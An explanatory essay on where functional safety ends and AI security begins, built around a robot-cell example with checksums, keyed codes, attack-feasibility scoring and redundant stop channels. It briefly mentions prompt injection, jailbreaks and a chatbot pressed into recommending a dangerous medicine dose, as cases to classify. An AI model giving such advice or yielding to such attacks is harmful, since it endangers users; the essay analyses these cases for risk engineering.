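# The boundary between AI security and functional safety

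## What functional safety and AI security each set out to prevent

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. It includes a valve that opens when the pressure in a tank climbs too high. The thickness of the tank's wall belongs to safety in general, because it protects people without responding to anything. Functional safety developed around plants, vehicles and machines whose electronics can hurt people by failing. AI security, which grew out of computer security, protects an AI system's data, model and operation against deliberate attacks, such as theft of the model or tampering with its training data.

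The two fields overlap when a machine that can injure someone relies on a trained model or has a network connection. Engineers in both fields then use controls, which are any technical or organisational measures that reduce a risk, such as a fence, a password or a training course. Some of these controls must withstand both breakdowns and intruders.

### Harm, hazard and tolerable risk

*Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, is a short guide for committees that deal with safety, published by the international engineering standards bodies ISO and IEC. Their safety standards take their basic vocabulary from it. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, so a heavy robot arm swinging near a person is a hazard even if it never touches anyone. Risk combines the probability of harm with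 its severity. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether people can then get out of the way.

ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level society accepts in a given context, based on its current values. Some risk always remains. Because the public tends to take "safe" to mean "protected from all hazards", ISO/IEC advise drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". They also call for the tolerable level to be reviewed when new technology makes an improvement affordable.

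Designers reduce risk in a fixed order. They first try to remove the hazard, then add guards and protective devices, and last rely on instructions to the user. They follow this order because a property of the design tends to stay effective, whereas a guard can fail or be defeated, and users do not always follow the manual. Functional safety belongs to the second step, according to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety systems that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

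The unit of work in that middle step is the safety function, which is meant to bring equipment to a safe state, or keep it there, when a particular hazardous event threatens. A safety function should be specific. IEC (2022), in an introduction to its general functional safety standard, IEC 61508, gives the example of a pressure vessel whose valve must open in 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. A sensor measures the pressure, a logic unit determines whether the valve must open, and the valve, called the final element, opens. The safety function includes all three parts, so it fails if the sensor stops working, just as it does if the valve jams.

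Such chains fail in two ways. Random hardware failures happen when parts degrade. Systematic failures come from mistakes, such as a wrong specification, a software bug or a botched modification. Replacing a part with an identical one fixes a random failure but not a systematic one, because the new part has the same mistake. In the 1970s designers worried mainly about hardware, but they had to take mistakes more seriously as systems grew more complex. IEC cites a study of 34 control-system incidents, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in which the specification was the primary cause in 44% of cases. More than 60% of the failures were already in the system before it entered service. The sample is small, but the findings explain why safety engineers spend so much effort on paperwork before building any hardware.

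### The robot cell

A robot arm moves metal parts between a conveyor and a bench in a workshop where people come and go. An overhead camera films the floor, and a neural network trained on pictures of people marks each person it detects in each frame. The arm's planning software uses those marks to slow the arm and route it around anyone nearby.

A much simpler system, with no learning in it, operates alongside this. Distance sensors scan the area around the arm in a horizontal plane at waist height. A conventional monitor, which is a small program with fixed rules, compares the measured distances with a stored limit of 1.0 m. The arm must stop when a person is nearer than that. The sensors cannot tell a person from a trolley, so the monitor treats any new object within the limit as a person, cuts power to the motors and applies the brakes. The 1.0 m limit is illustrative; designers of real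 cells calculate the distance from the arm's speed and stopping time.

In the IEC's terms, the sensors, the monitor and the cut-off together form the safety function, and the neural network is outside it. TR 5469 covers this arrangement, in which a safety function without AI guards AI-controlled equipment, as well as the harder case where the AI is part of the safety function.

Two more parts matter because they let people change the cell. A technician with a laptop can use a maintenance interface to read diagnostics, alter the stop distance, and switch on a bypass that disables the monitor. The bypass is there because someone calibrating the arm may have to stand next to it while it moves. The manufacturer uses an update channel to send new versions of the network and of the monitor's software. Both are ordinary features. IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for process plants such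 as refineries, requires access protection for maintenance interfaces and their bypass functions. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* sets out these requirements clause by clause.

### Assets, threats, vulnerabilities and attacks

Security engineers begin with an asset, which Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines as a system resource that a security policy must protect, that a countermeasure exists to protect, or that the system needs for its mission. In the cell, the trained network and the stored figure of 1.0 m are both assets. A threat is a potential for violation of security. The definition that InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, reproduces from Shirey's glossary covers any entity, circumstance, capability, action or event that could cause harm.

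Not all security terms imply malice. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*, and several cover weaknesses that somebody may exploit on purpose or trigger by accident. Shirey, by contrast, defines an attack as an intentional act by which an entity tries to evade security services and violate a system's security policy. An active attack tries to change the system or affect its operation, while a passive one only tries to learn something from it. The attacker may be an outsider, or an insider who misuses their permission to use the system.

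*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) applies these ideas to AI. It defines AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, preserving confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody alters things without authority) and availability (the system works when its users need it). Suppose the cell's maintenance interface still has its factory password, and a former contractor with a grudge remembers it. The unchanged password is the vulnerability, the contractor is the threat, and the attack occurs when he logs in and changes the stop distance.

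The same contractor might instead copy the neural network and sell it to a competitor. That would be a serious security breach, but it would put nobody at risk of injury, so it falls outside functional safety. A worn relay in the power cut-off is the reverse case, because it is dangerous but involves no adversary. Neither discipline contains the other, at least on these definitions, and communities disagree about where to draw the line between them.

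### One injury, three causes

Now let the arm strike a technician and break her shoulder. The harm is the same in each of three stories.

In the first case, a distance sensor has degraded and always reports 3 m, regardless of what is in front of it. The planning software slows the arm because the network has detected a person, but it relies on the monitor to stop the arm. The monitor doesn't stop it because the sensor still reports 3 m. This is a random hardware failure, the oldest concern of functional safety.

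In the second, she is crouching to pick up a dropped bolt. The network was trained mostly on pictures of people standing and does not recognise her, so the arm neither slows nor changes course. The distance sensors also miss her because they sweep a plane above her. Every component works as its makers built it, and a new copy of the cell would injure her in the same way. The gap under the sensors is a specification error, like the largest group in the British study. The network's failure to recognise her is harder to classify because nobody wrote down what a person looks like. A separate standard, ISO 21448, deals with harm from this kind of performance limitation.

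In the third story, an intruder has used the maintenance interface to change 1.0 m to 0.2 m. The sensors measure correctly, the monitor compares correctly, and the cut-off opens when the rule requires, which is now too late. A self-test for faulty components would pass.

An intruder can cause the same result in other ways. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* distinguishes intrusions that create a hazard, intrusions that make an existing hazard more frequent, and intrusions that stop a safety function from working properly. The altered threshold is of the last kind. As an example of the second kind, the chapter describes a chemical reactor that engineers expect to overheat no more than once a year. If malicious interference makes it overheat daily, the reactor may wear out early and the safety analysis no longer describes the plant. Lin and colleagues therefore insist that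 emergency shutdown mechanisms need their own security measures. In the cell, a malicious person would most like to reach the part that everyone relies on when something goes wrong.

### Why a checksum stops noise and not an attacker

A control that works well against accidents can be worthless against malice, as Lin and colleagues show with a standard example from computer networking. Alice sends Bob a message m over a noisy line, along with a checksum, S = CRC(m), a short value computed from the message by a public formula. Bob applies the same formula to the message he receives, m′, and accepts it only if CRC(m′) equals S. Noise that flips a few bits will almost certainly make the two values differ, so Bob will detect the error. But Eve, an adversary who can alter what is sent over the line, also knows the formula. She can write her own message, compute the matching checksum and send both,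 and Bob will accept her message.

The stop distance in the cell is a simple example of this. Suppose the monitor stores it in millimetres as 1000, along with a toy checksum that adds up the digits, which gives 1. If a memory fault turns the leading 1 into a 0, the digits add up to 0, so the monitor detects a mismatch with the stored checksum and stops the arm. But when the intruder writes 200, he also changes the checksum to 2, and the monitor finds no mismatch. Real checksums use much better formulas, but the intruder can still compute them because the formulas aren't secret.

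Alice's remedy is a message authentication code, S = MAC(m, k), computed from the message m and a secret key k that only she and Bob hold. Eve can still change the message, but without the key she cannot compute the matching code. If the code is n bits long and the method is sound, a blind guess has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of succeeding. Shirey had similarly pointed out in 2007 that whoever changes the data can change the checksum to match, so the checksum itself needs cryptographic protection against active attack.

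The keyed code also catches noise, but it adds ways to fail that a checksum doesn't have. Somebody must create, store and replace the key, and if the monitor loses its copy it will reject genuine sensor readings, so its designers have to make sure that rejection stops the arm. The code also doesn't stop an intruder who has a technician's password if the maintenance interface computes a valid code for whatever a logged-in technician types. That intruder can get a valid code for 0.2 m. The keyed code protects against an adversary who can write to the line or the memory and does not have the key. Such a statement of who might attack, what they can reach and what they want is a threat model, and a security control means little without one.

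### The standards, and what remains to settle

Each discipline has its own standards. IEC 61508 is the general standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems, and ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles. IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial automation, from the plant owner's policies to technical requirements on individual components. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles. The cell's builders would work mainly with IEC 61508, its offshoots for machinery, and IEC 62443.

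None of the four families was originally designed for neural networks. The Bureau of Indian Standards text notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. In May 2026, when Belliardi surveyed the field in *Standards Landscape, Ongoing Activities & Strategy* (2026), committees were still drafting ISO/IEC 22440, a successor with actual requirements. Belliardi, who is secretary of the IEC committee for industrial automation but was giving his own opinion, thought security standards for AI-heavy manufacturing were further behind than the safety standards, and more urgent. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), a report on applying IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together, opens by noting that even "safety" and "security" mean different things in different documents.

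The builders of the cell have to decide whether the keyed code that protects the stop distance is a safety control, a security control or both, because that determines which standard applies and which team is responsible for it. They also have to decide what evidence would show that the code works, when one team is used to asking how often a part fails and the other asks what an attacker can do. And it must be clear who is accountable if the arm injures someone anyway.

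## Three ways to draw the line between safety and security

The builders of the robot cell need to agree on what separates safety from security before they can decide which kind of control the keyed code is. Engineers and researchers have proposed three tests: whether somebody meant to cause the harm, whether the system harms the world or the world harms the system, and what standard the system has to meet and who sets it. All three classify a worn relay as a safety problem and a stolen neural network as a security problem, but they give different answers in harder cases.

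The line between safety and security has long been unclear. Safety engineering began in the 1950s and cyber security in the 1960s, but McDermid (2025) writes in *AI Safety and Security* that the two "have not been well integrated". *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared the definitions of safety and security used in the power grid, nuclear generation and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps.

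### A clash of vocabularies

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, argued that anyone managing the risks of AI needs both disciplines, whatever they are called. The researchers worried that people would agree on a word but mean different things by it. For example, researchers might lobby for "AI safety" regulations, assuming that safety includes protection from attackers. Officials who normally separate safety from security might then write rules that cover accidents but not attacks.

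Something similar had already happened with medical devices. US manufacturers had to manage safety risks, yet in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Research funding was also split. A US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded work on securing them against adversaries, while a military programme paid for defences against attacks on AI. Qi and colleagues also counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security" in Touvron and colleagues' 2023 report on a large language model. None of the five was in a passage about AI security. The count shows which vocabulary the developer used, but it is weak evidence of what a developer does.

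Translation makes the line even harder to draw, because Chinese, Russian and Spanish each have one word for both safety and security. In *Safety Versus Security*, a 2023 conference paper about the nuclear industry, Clements and StJohn-Green imagine a manager refusing money for security because "Seguridad is already funded". Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, proposes that Chinese engineers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* for security. English has two words, but its speakers still disagree about where safety ends and security begins.

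### Intent

Lin and colleagues distinguish AI safety from AI security by intent. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harm to people, institutions or surroundings, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. AI security deals with intentional attacks by an adversary. Jore (2019) notes in *The conceptual and scientific demarcation of security in contrast to safety* that academic definitions of safety and security often rely on intentionality.

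Lin and colleagues sort misuse of AI in the same way. They count it as a safety failure when a language model gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data and a user relies on it. They count it as a security failure when an attacker gets malicious code out of a model through prompt injection, which means inserting hostile instructions into the text the model reads. The distinction is practical because accidents and attacks call for different tools, as in the checksum example.

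But intent is often hard to establish. Suppose the cell's log shows that a technician's account changed the stop distance from 1.0 m to 0.2 m. The technician may have meant to type 2.0, or the former contractor may have used the account. The log entry and the injury would be the same in both cases. A designer has even less evidence of intent, because nobody has done anything yet. Qi and colleagues also describe a grey area in which people feed hostile inputs to an AI system out of curiosity or for amusement, with no plan to hurt anyone.

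Several current definitions of security cover accidents as well as attacks, so they don't separate security from safety by intent. One is in the draft new edition of IEC 62443-1-1, the part of the industrial security standard that sets out general concepts. Belliardi reproduces the definition, which includes freedom from "unauthorized or accidental change, destruction or loss". A memory fault that corrupts the cell's stored stop distance is therefore a security matter under this definition and a safety matter for Lin and colleagues. The draft also defines cyber security more narrowly, without mentioning accidents. A Royal Society (2026) article introducing a journal issue on AI in safety-critical systems also covers accidents, calling for secure AI to withstand "malicious or inadvertent perturbations".

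Some definitions of safety include harm from deliberate attacks. The definition in IEC 61508, like the one in Guide 51, does not restrict the cause of the risk. A robot arm that an intruder has reprogrammed can be as dangerous as one with a broken sensor. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), which deals with AI systems that take actions on a user's behalf, uses safety as the umbrella term for preventing unacceptable outcomes, "whether accidental or adversarial". Security is then the narrower job of protecting the system and its assets from adversaries. Lin and colleagues accept that a broad sense of "safety" can be useful in public debate, but think the field now needs more precise terms.

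### Direction of harm

The second test uses the direction of the harm, regardless of motive. Clements and StJohn-Green quote a slogan that defines safety as "the system must not harm the world" and security as the reverse, that the world must not harm the system. They trace it to the software engineer Barry Boehm, by way of Axelrod's 2013 textbook *Engineering Safe and Secure Software Systems*. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe this as the classical usage among engineers of critical systems such as aircraft flight controls. Qi and colleagues also use it to describe what each discipline is meant to protect.

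Classifying incidents by the direction of harm works well on simple cases, because it doesn't require guessing at anyone's state of mind. When the arm breaks a technician's shoulder, the failure is one of safety because the system harmed someone around it, while the contractor copying and selling the neural network is a security failure because someone outside the system harmed it.

Taken literally, though, the slogan covers too much. Lightning that burns out the monitor is a case of the world harming the system, but few engineers would call a lightning rod a security control. Qi and colleagues avoid this problem by specifying harm from malicious external actors, which makes intent part of the distinction again. Zhao avoids it by specifying threats, and accepts that the slogan is "not a complete definition".

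The answer also depends on where the system ends. Bloomfield and Rushby count people as part of the wider system and warn that engineers often cause failures by drawing the boundary around the equipment alone. That is good advice for a safety engineer, but if the cell's technician is part of the system, her sabotage no longer counts as the world harming the system. Zhao and most security engineers would still treat a malicious insider as a security problem.

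Many incidents involve harm in both directions. When the intruder alters the stop distance, the world harms the system, and when the arm then hits someone, the system harms the world. Zhao describes the two directions as a loop, because features added for safety or upkeep can also let attackers in. Zhao's examples are remote diagnostic interfaces, emergency maintenance passwords and update channels, and the cell has close equivalents of all three.

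Zhao's case of an automated vehicle shows why it helps to distinguish the two directions even when one incident involves both. The manufacturer argues that the vehicle has a mitigation for every hazardous scenario its engineers have identified. An attacker then gets past the signature check on software updates and installs a version that changes a perception threshold. The attack begins as a security problem, but it defeats the safety argument. If reviewers use one word for both, they may check only whether the engineers' list of hazards was complete, and never ask for a threat model or for evidence that the signature check works.

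Clements and StJohn-Green argue instead that the slogan's symmetry is misleading. It suggests that a safety team and a security team, working separately, will together cover every risk without interfering with each other, but the two teams start from incompatible assumptions. Safety analysis generally assumes that the system matches its design, whereas security analysis assumes that an adversary will change it. Even a careful safety analysis of the cell with its 1.0 m limit no longer applies once somebody changes that limit to 0.2 m.

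### Reference, scope and end state

Singhal (2026) compares the standards that safety and security have to meet in *The Conscience Fallacy*, and finds three contrasts. The comparison starts from Guide 51's definition of safety, which is based on tolerable risk, and a formal definition of security from Bishop's textbook *Computer Security*. In Bishop's account, a security policy divides all of a system's possible states into authorised and unauthorised ones. A breach is any entry into an unauthorised state, and a security mechanism is whatever enforces the policy.

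Safety and security therefore differ in *reference*, since engineers measure safety against the risk that society tolerates and security against a policy that the system's owner writes. They also differ in *scope*. Safety covers the whole system, including the people in it and their foreseeable misuse, while security mechanisms protect the boundaries set in a policy, often around a single component. The *end state* differs too. Safety work can stop when society tolerates the remaining risk, at least until conditions change. The owner has to choose a stopping point for security work against an adversary who adapts, because there is no equivalent point at which that work is finished.

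Singhal illustrates this with a gun, which is secure if it is in a safe that only its owner can open. A society is safe when people do not fire guns at each other, which depends more on laws, training and norms than on locks.

The robot cell is a less dramatic example. Suppose the owner's policy allows only logged-in technicians to change the stop distance. A technician logs in and sets it to 0.2 m because the production manager wants fewer stoppages. Nobody has breached the policy, but the cell is now dangerous. Suppose instead that the contractor breaks in and, for reasons of his own, sets the distance to 3 m. That is a breach, yet the people near the arm are better protected, even if the arm does little work. A test based on intent alone would not distinguish the technician's change from an ordinary accident, or show that the contractor's change made nobody less safe.

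Singhal considers these contrasts consistent with the intent line and calls them "not fixed borders". Singhal then applies them to the safety frameworks that AI developers write for their own models, and concludes that those frameworks look far more like security than safety.

The contrast in reference is the most useful of the three, though "the risk society tolerates" is less firm than it sounds. Bloomfield and Rushby call it a social and political question that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. Societies seem to tolerate deaths from cars more readily than deaths from planes or trains. Bloomfield and Rushby also report a judgement that being killed by an autonomous vehicle is 100 times less tolerable than being killed in an accident that a human driver starts. For a robot cell, the manufacturer or employer usually estimates the risk and decides whether it is tolerable, subject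 to standards and regulators. The difference is that outsiders can tell the employer its decision is wrong, even if the employer followed its own rules.

Scope is the weakest contrast. Singhal partly concedes this, noting that engineers can build security across a whole system. The requirements of IEC 62443, for example, are not confined to a single boundary. The contrast in end state is stronger. Clements and StJohn-Green argue that security reviews should not simply follow the safety review schedule, because an attack on a different industry can invalidate a plant's assumptions overnight, even if nothing in the plant has changed.

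### Five hard cases

The differences are easiest to see when all three tests face the same incidents. Four of these could happen in or around the cell:

- A technician switches on the bypass to calibrate the arm, goes to answer a phone call and forgets to switch it off.
- A worker in a hurry ducks under the plane that the distance sensors sweep, to grab a part without stopping the arm. Guide 51 expects designers to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse" of this kind.
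- The intruder cuts the stop distance to 0.2 m and the arm injures someone.
- A worker's jacket has a sticker on it whose pattern happens to make the neural network miss her. Nobody designed it to do that. The arm does not slow down, and only the monitor is left to stop it.

In the fifth, a user keeps pressing a chatbot until it recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine.

| Case | Intent | Direction of harm | Reference, scope and end state |
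|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten bypass | Safety | Safety if the technician counts as part of the system; otherwise both | Safety; also security if the owner's policy forbids leaving the bypass on |
| Foreseeable misuse | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Intruder causes an injury | Security | Both, one after the other | Both: the intruder breaks the owner's policy and exposes people to intolerable risk |
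| Sticker that happens to fool the camera | Safety | Both if read literally; safety if only hostile influences count | Safety: nobody has broken a policy |
| Chatbot gives dangerous advice | Security if the user is hostile; unclear if the user is curious or desperate | Both: the user subverts the model, and the advice can hurt someone | Security if the developer's policy forbids the advice; also safety if the risk is more than society tolerates |

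Foreseeable misuse is the only case that all three classify the same way, and this depends on what "intent" means. The worker ducks under the sensors on purpose, so "intent" has to mean an intention to attack or do harm, not just a deliberate act. Zhao's comparison of the two fields lists "foreseeable misuse" among the sources of safety risk and plain "misuse" among the sources of security risk. A risk register entry labelled only "misuse" therefore leaves it unclear whether the team means a safety risk or a security risk.

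Bishop's definition of a security breach does not require malicious intent. A technician who forgets to turn off the bypass therefore commits a breach if the owner's policy makes "bypass on, nobody calibrating" an unauthorised state for the cell. The draft of IEC 62443-1-1 could lead to a similar result, because it covers accidental change. Treating the mistake as a security problem makes some sense, because a bypass that switches itself off after ten minutes would protect people from a forgetful technician and also limit what an intruder could do with it.

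Under the intent test, the intruder's case counts only as security, although the injury is the main reason anyone would investigate it. Lin and colleagues deal with this by treating the breach as the cause of a safety failure. Qi and colleagues describe the same chain by its direction, from a failure to protect the system to harm that safety is meant to prevent. Intent therefore classifies only the start of the incident, which direction of harm describes in full.

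Drawing the line by intent gives its strangest result with the sticker, because identical camera images can fall on different sides. If somebody had designed the same pattern to fool the network, it would be an adversarial input (an input shaped to make a trained model give a wrong output), and the case would move from safety to security.

The chatbot case resembles an argument that Qi and colleagues joined in 2024. Critics of research on jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, said that the bomb-making instructions people extracted were too naive to be dangerous. Qi and colleagues replied that a restriction is a property the system is supposed to keep, so breaking it is a security failure even if the answer is useless. They expected the possible harm to grow as models became more powerful. The direction test can accommodate both views because it treats damage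 to the system and damage to the world separately. Intent is less helpful here because a developer usually cannot tell whether a persistent user is malicious, frightened or bored.

### Choosing a criterion for the job

Intent is the best guide to choosing an analysis method, provided the question is whether somebody could cause the event on purpose, not whether somebody did. Hazard analysis is the safety procedure that finds hazards and rates their risk. Threat analysis is the security procedure that finds attack paths and rates their risk. The distinction matters because an attacker, unlike a worn relay, reacts to a defence. For the forgotten bypass, the builders should run both analyses, since a technician could leave it on by mistake and an intruder could switch it on deliberately. Most accidental changes to a networked machine could also be made deliberately. Direction of harm then shows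 how to connect the analyses. Once the threat analysis finds a way to alter the stop distance, the hazard analysis has to cover what the arm would do to people nearby.

For *choosing a standard of proof*, Singhal's contrasts work better because they identify what a team has to show and who can reject it. Calling the monitor safe requires evidence that the remaining risk to people is tolerable, while calling it secure requires evidence that the owner's policy holds against a stated threat model. The keyed code has to support both claims, and each needs its own proof. The security team must show that an attacker without the key cannot change the stop distance unnoticed, and the safety team must show that the arm stops if the monitor loses the key.

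Intent seems the most natural dividing line when *assigning blame*, but this is also where it is easiest to misuse. It separates the contractor who sabotaged the cell from the technician who forgot a switch, and few people would want to treat them alike. It does not settle whether the owner should have changed the factory password or whether the manufacturer should have put a timer on the bypass. Qi and colleagues give an example from US law. A company that released a model with no guardrails could be liable for the harm it caused. If the company had followed best practice and users deliberately got around the guardrails, a court might find that the users' actions broke the causal link between the company and the harm. The court would still consider what the company had done to stop them, so the users' intent alone would not decide the case.

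## Why a failure rate cannot describe an attacker

The safety and security teams must both estimate what can go wrong in the cell before calling the risk acceptable. Safety engineers can often start from a failure rate, such as how many relays of a given model stick each year. Security engineers have no such rate for the former contractor who remembers the factory password, so they grade how easy his attack would be. This difference matters most when the builders add a backup and want to know how much it reduces the risk.

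### Which faults have rates

IEC 61508 sorts every failure of a safety system into random hardware failures, which come from worn parts, and systematic failures, which come from mistakes. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) reproduces these definitions and warns that "random" here means that equipment breaks, not what it means in statistics. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will stick, but a large number of relays will fail at a fairly predictable rate. According to a note in the standard, engineers cannot accurately quantify systematic failures because they cannot easily predict the events that lead to them.

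Safety engineers therefore calculate failure rates for hardware faults and guard against design mistakes with reviews, tests and documentation at every stage. A calculation for the cell would include wear in the distance sensors and the relay, but not the gap beneath the sensors' plane, which a careful review of the specification ought to catch.

Researchers disagree about whether design mistakes have a failure rate. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) takes the traditional view that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that "systematic" describes how a fault causes a failure, not when failures occur. A bug causes a failure every time the same input and internal state recur, but the owner doesn't know when that will happen. Software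 can therefore have a failure rate as long as the pattern of use stays roughly the same, but an attacker can change that pattern.

### Grading an attack path

The car security standard ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), defines risk in terms of impact and attack feasibility rather than probability. Impact is the size of the damage, and attack feasibility is how easily someone could carry out a particular attack.

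*Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) describes the procedure. The analyst lists the assets, works out how someone could compromise each one, and rates the resulting safety, financial, operational and privacy damage from negligible to severe. The analyst then traces the attack paths and rates the feasibility of each as high, medium, low or very low. If several paths lead to the same damage, the analyst uses the most feasible one. Finally, the analyst combines the damage and feasibility ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5, using a matrix or formula that the organisation chooses.

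One way to rate attack feasibility is to add up points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, opportunity and equipment that an attack requires. *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* (Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, 2025) reproduces a scoring table in which up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The approach comes from a general method for evaluating IT products, so it can be applied to a robot cell as well as a car.

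The table below shows scores for an attack that changes the cell's stop distance. At first the factory password still works. The owner then replaces it, disconnects the maintenance interface from the network and adds the keyed code. Later, somebody publishes a simple tool that defeats the new protection. The category chosen in each case is illustrative.

| What the attack needs | Factory password | After the owner's changes | After publication of the tool |
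|---|---|---|---|
| Time | One week: 0 | Six months: 4 | One week: 0 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | Restricted: 3 | Confidential: 7 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 7 | 25 | 4 |
| Feasibility | High | Very low | High |

The points are set by convention rather than measured. Six months of work scores 4 here but 10 in the version that Abouelnaga and Jakobs give for EVITA, a vehicle security project. Röttgermann and colleagues compared this method with a scheme called HEAVENS, which leaves out time. They used a formula to fill in the missing time score and tried all 256 combinations of the other four factors. The two methods agreed in 189 cases and differed by one level in the rest. Röttgermann and colleagues also expect experts to disagree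 about the inputs, which no scoring system can fix. Committees are building on these ratings nonetheless. *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (Wooderson, 2025) describes a draft that would let a customer specify the feasibility rating a control should achieve.

Feasibility ratings also combine differently from probabilities. If an accident requires two independent faults, a safety engineer multiplies their probabilities and gets a much smaller number. If an attack requires two steps, EVITA gives the whole attack the rating of the harder step. Adding a second defense that is no harder to defeat than the first therefore leaves the rating unchanged.

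### Adding a second stop channel

Suppose the builders add a second stop channel to the cell, with its own distance sensors, monitor and power cut-off. Either channel can stop the arm, so the arm keeps moving only if both fail. Each channel fails on 1 demand in 100, where a demand is an occasion when the arm has to stop. If the failures are independent, both fail on 1 demand in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01).

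Real channels are rarely independent. A common-cause failure occurs when one cause disables several components at about the same time. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) explains that this takes both a root cause and something that links the components. In the cell, the root cause might be a calibration mistake, and the link might be that the same technician calibrates both channels.

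The usual way to model this is with a beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. If β is 5%, the probability that both channels fail is:

0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² = 0.0005 + 0.00009 ≈ 0.0006

The probability that both channels fail is about 6 in 10,000, or six times what it would be if their failures were independent. Shared causes produce only 5% of each channel's failures, but about 85% of the cases in which both fail.

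Engineers often estimate β from a checklist. The IEC 61508 checklist has 37 questions, according to *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat. The standard's range for β is 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics and 1% to 10% for field equipment, according to *The importance of considering common cause with redundant systems* by the consultancy exida.

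Field data suggest that these estimates can be too low. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. They proposed values of 11% to 20% for equipment such as valves and gas detectors, for which an industry handbook had given 5% to 7%. The new values are rough, because there were few common-cause events and the number varied widely between installations. With a β of 15%, both of the cell's channels would fail on about 16 demands in 10,000, which is still only about a sixth as often as a single channel would fail.

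Now suppose the two channels are identical and an intruder has an exploit (a working method of attack) that disables one of them. The same exploit will disable the other. If it works with probability q, both channels fail with probability q, not q², so the second channel adds almost no protection against this attack. The figure of 1 in 100 can't be used to estimate q, because it covers only failures from wear and ordinary mistakes.

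It may still add some protection against other attacks. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the 13 root name servers that help computers find addresses on the internet. If each server has its own strong password, an attacker who has to guess them all faces 13 times the work. If all the servers contain the same back door, the extra work is minimal. And if corrupting one server can subvert the rest, having more servers gives the attacker more places to start. The cell has a similar weakness against an intruder who only wants to halt production, since he can stop the arm by triggering either channel.

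### What diversity restores

The builders could instead use a pressure-sensitive mat as the second channel, wired directly to the motor relay with no software. An exploit for the monitor wouldn't work on the mat, so the intruder would need another way to disable the mat, probably by visiting the workshop. The mat would also detect a technician crouching below the distance sensors. Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for making each layer strong where the others are weak.

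They use a standard formula to show what diversity can achieve. They apply it to pairs of intrusion detectors, but it works for stop channels too. Let θA(x) and θB(x) be the probabilities that channels A and B fail in situation x, and let QA and QB be the averages of those probabilities over all situations, weighted by how often each one occurs. Then:

P(both fail) = QA × QB + cov(θA, θB)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the channels tend to fail in the same situations and negative when they tend to fail in different ones. Suppose the air is dusty half the time, and each channel fails, independently of the other, on 2% of demands in dusty air but never in clean air. Each channel then fails on 1% of demands overall, but both fail on 2 in 10,000, twice the rate expected if their failures were independent overall. If instead one channel fails only in dusty air and the other only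 in clean air, they never fail together, so diverse channels can fail together less often than independent ones.

Building two versions separately doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers wrote the same program without communicating, and their programs failed together far more often than independence would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs. In a million random tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Many of these shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

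Diversity was still useful. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 to 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 had no failures.

Diversity doesn't protect a system against every error or attack. Two different channels can both correctly implement a specification that wrongly gives 0.5 m instead of 1.0 m. If both receive updates through the same update mechanism, an intruder who controls it can change both. A determined attacker can also develop a second exploit. Even with diverse channels, the builders don't know how often anyone will attack, so they still cannot calculate a failure rate that includes attacks.

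### Search, adaptation and stale estimates

The formula weights each situation by how often it occurs. For accidents, those weights depend on factors such as weather, wear and people's habits. An attacker can choose the situation, so the worst case matters, not the average. If both channels fail in even one situation an attacker can create, they can make both fail whenever they like.

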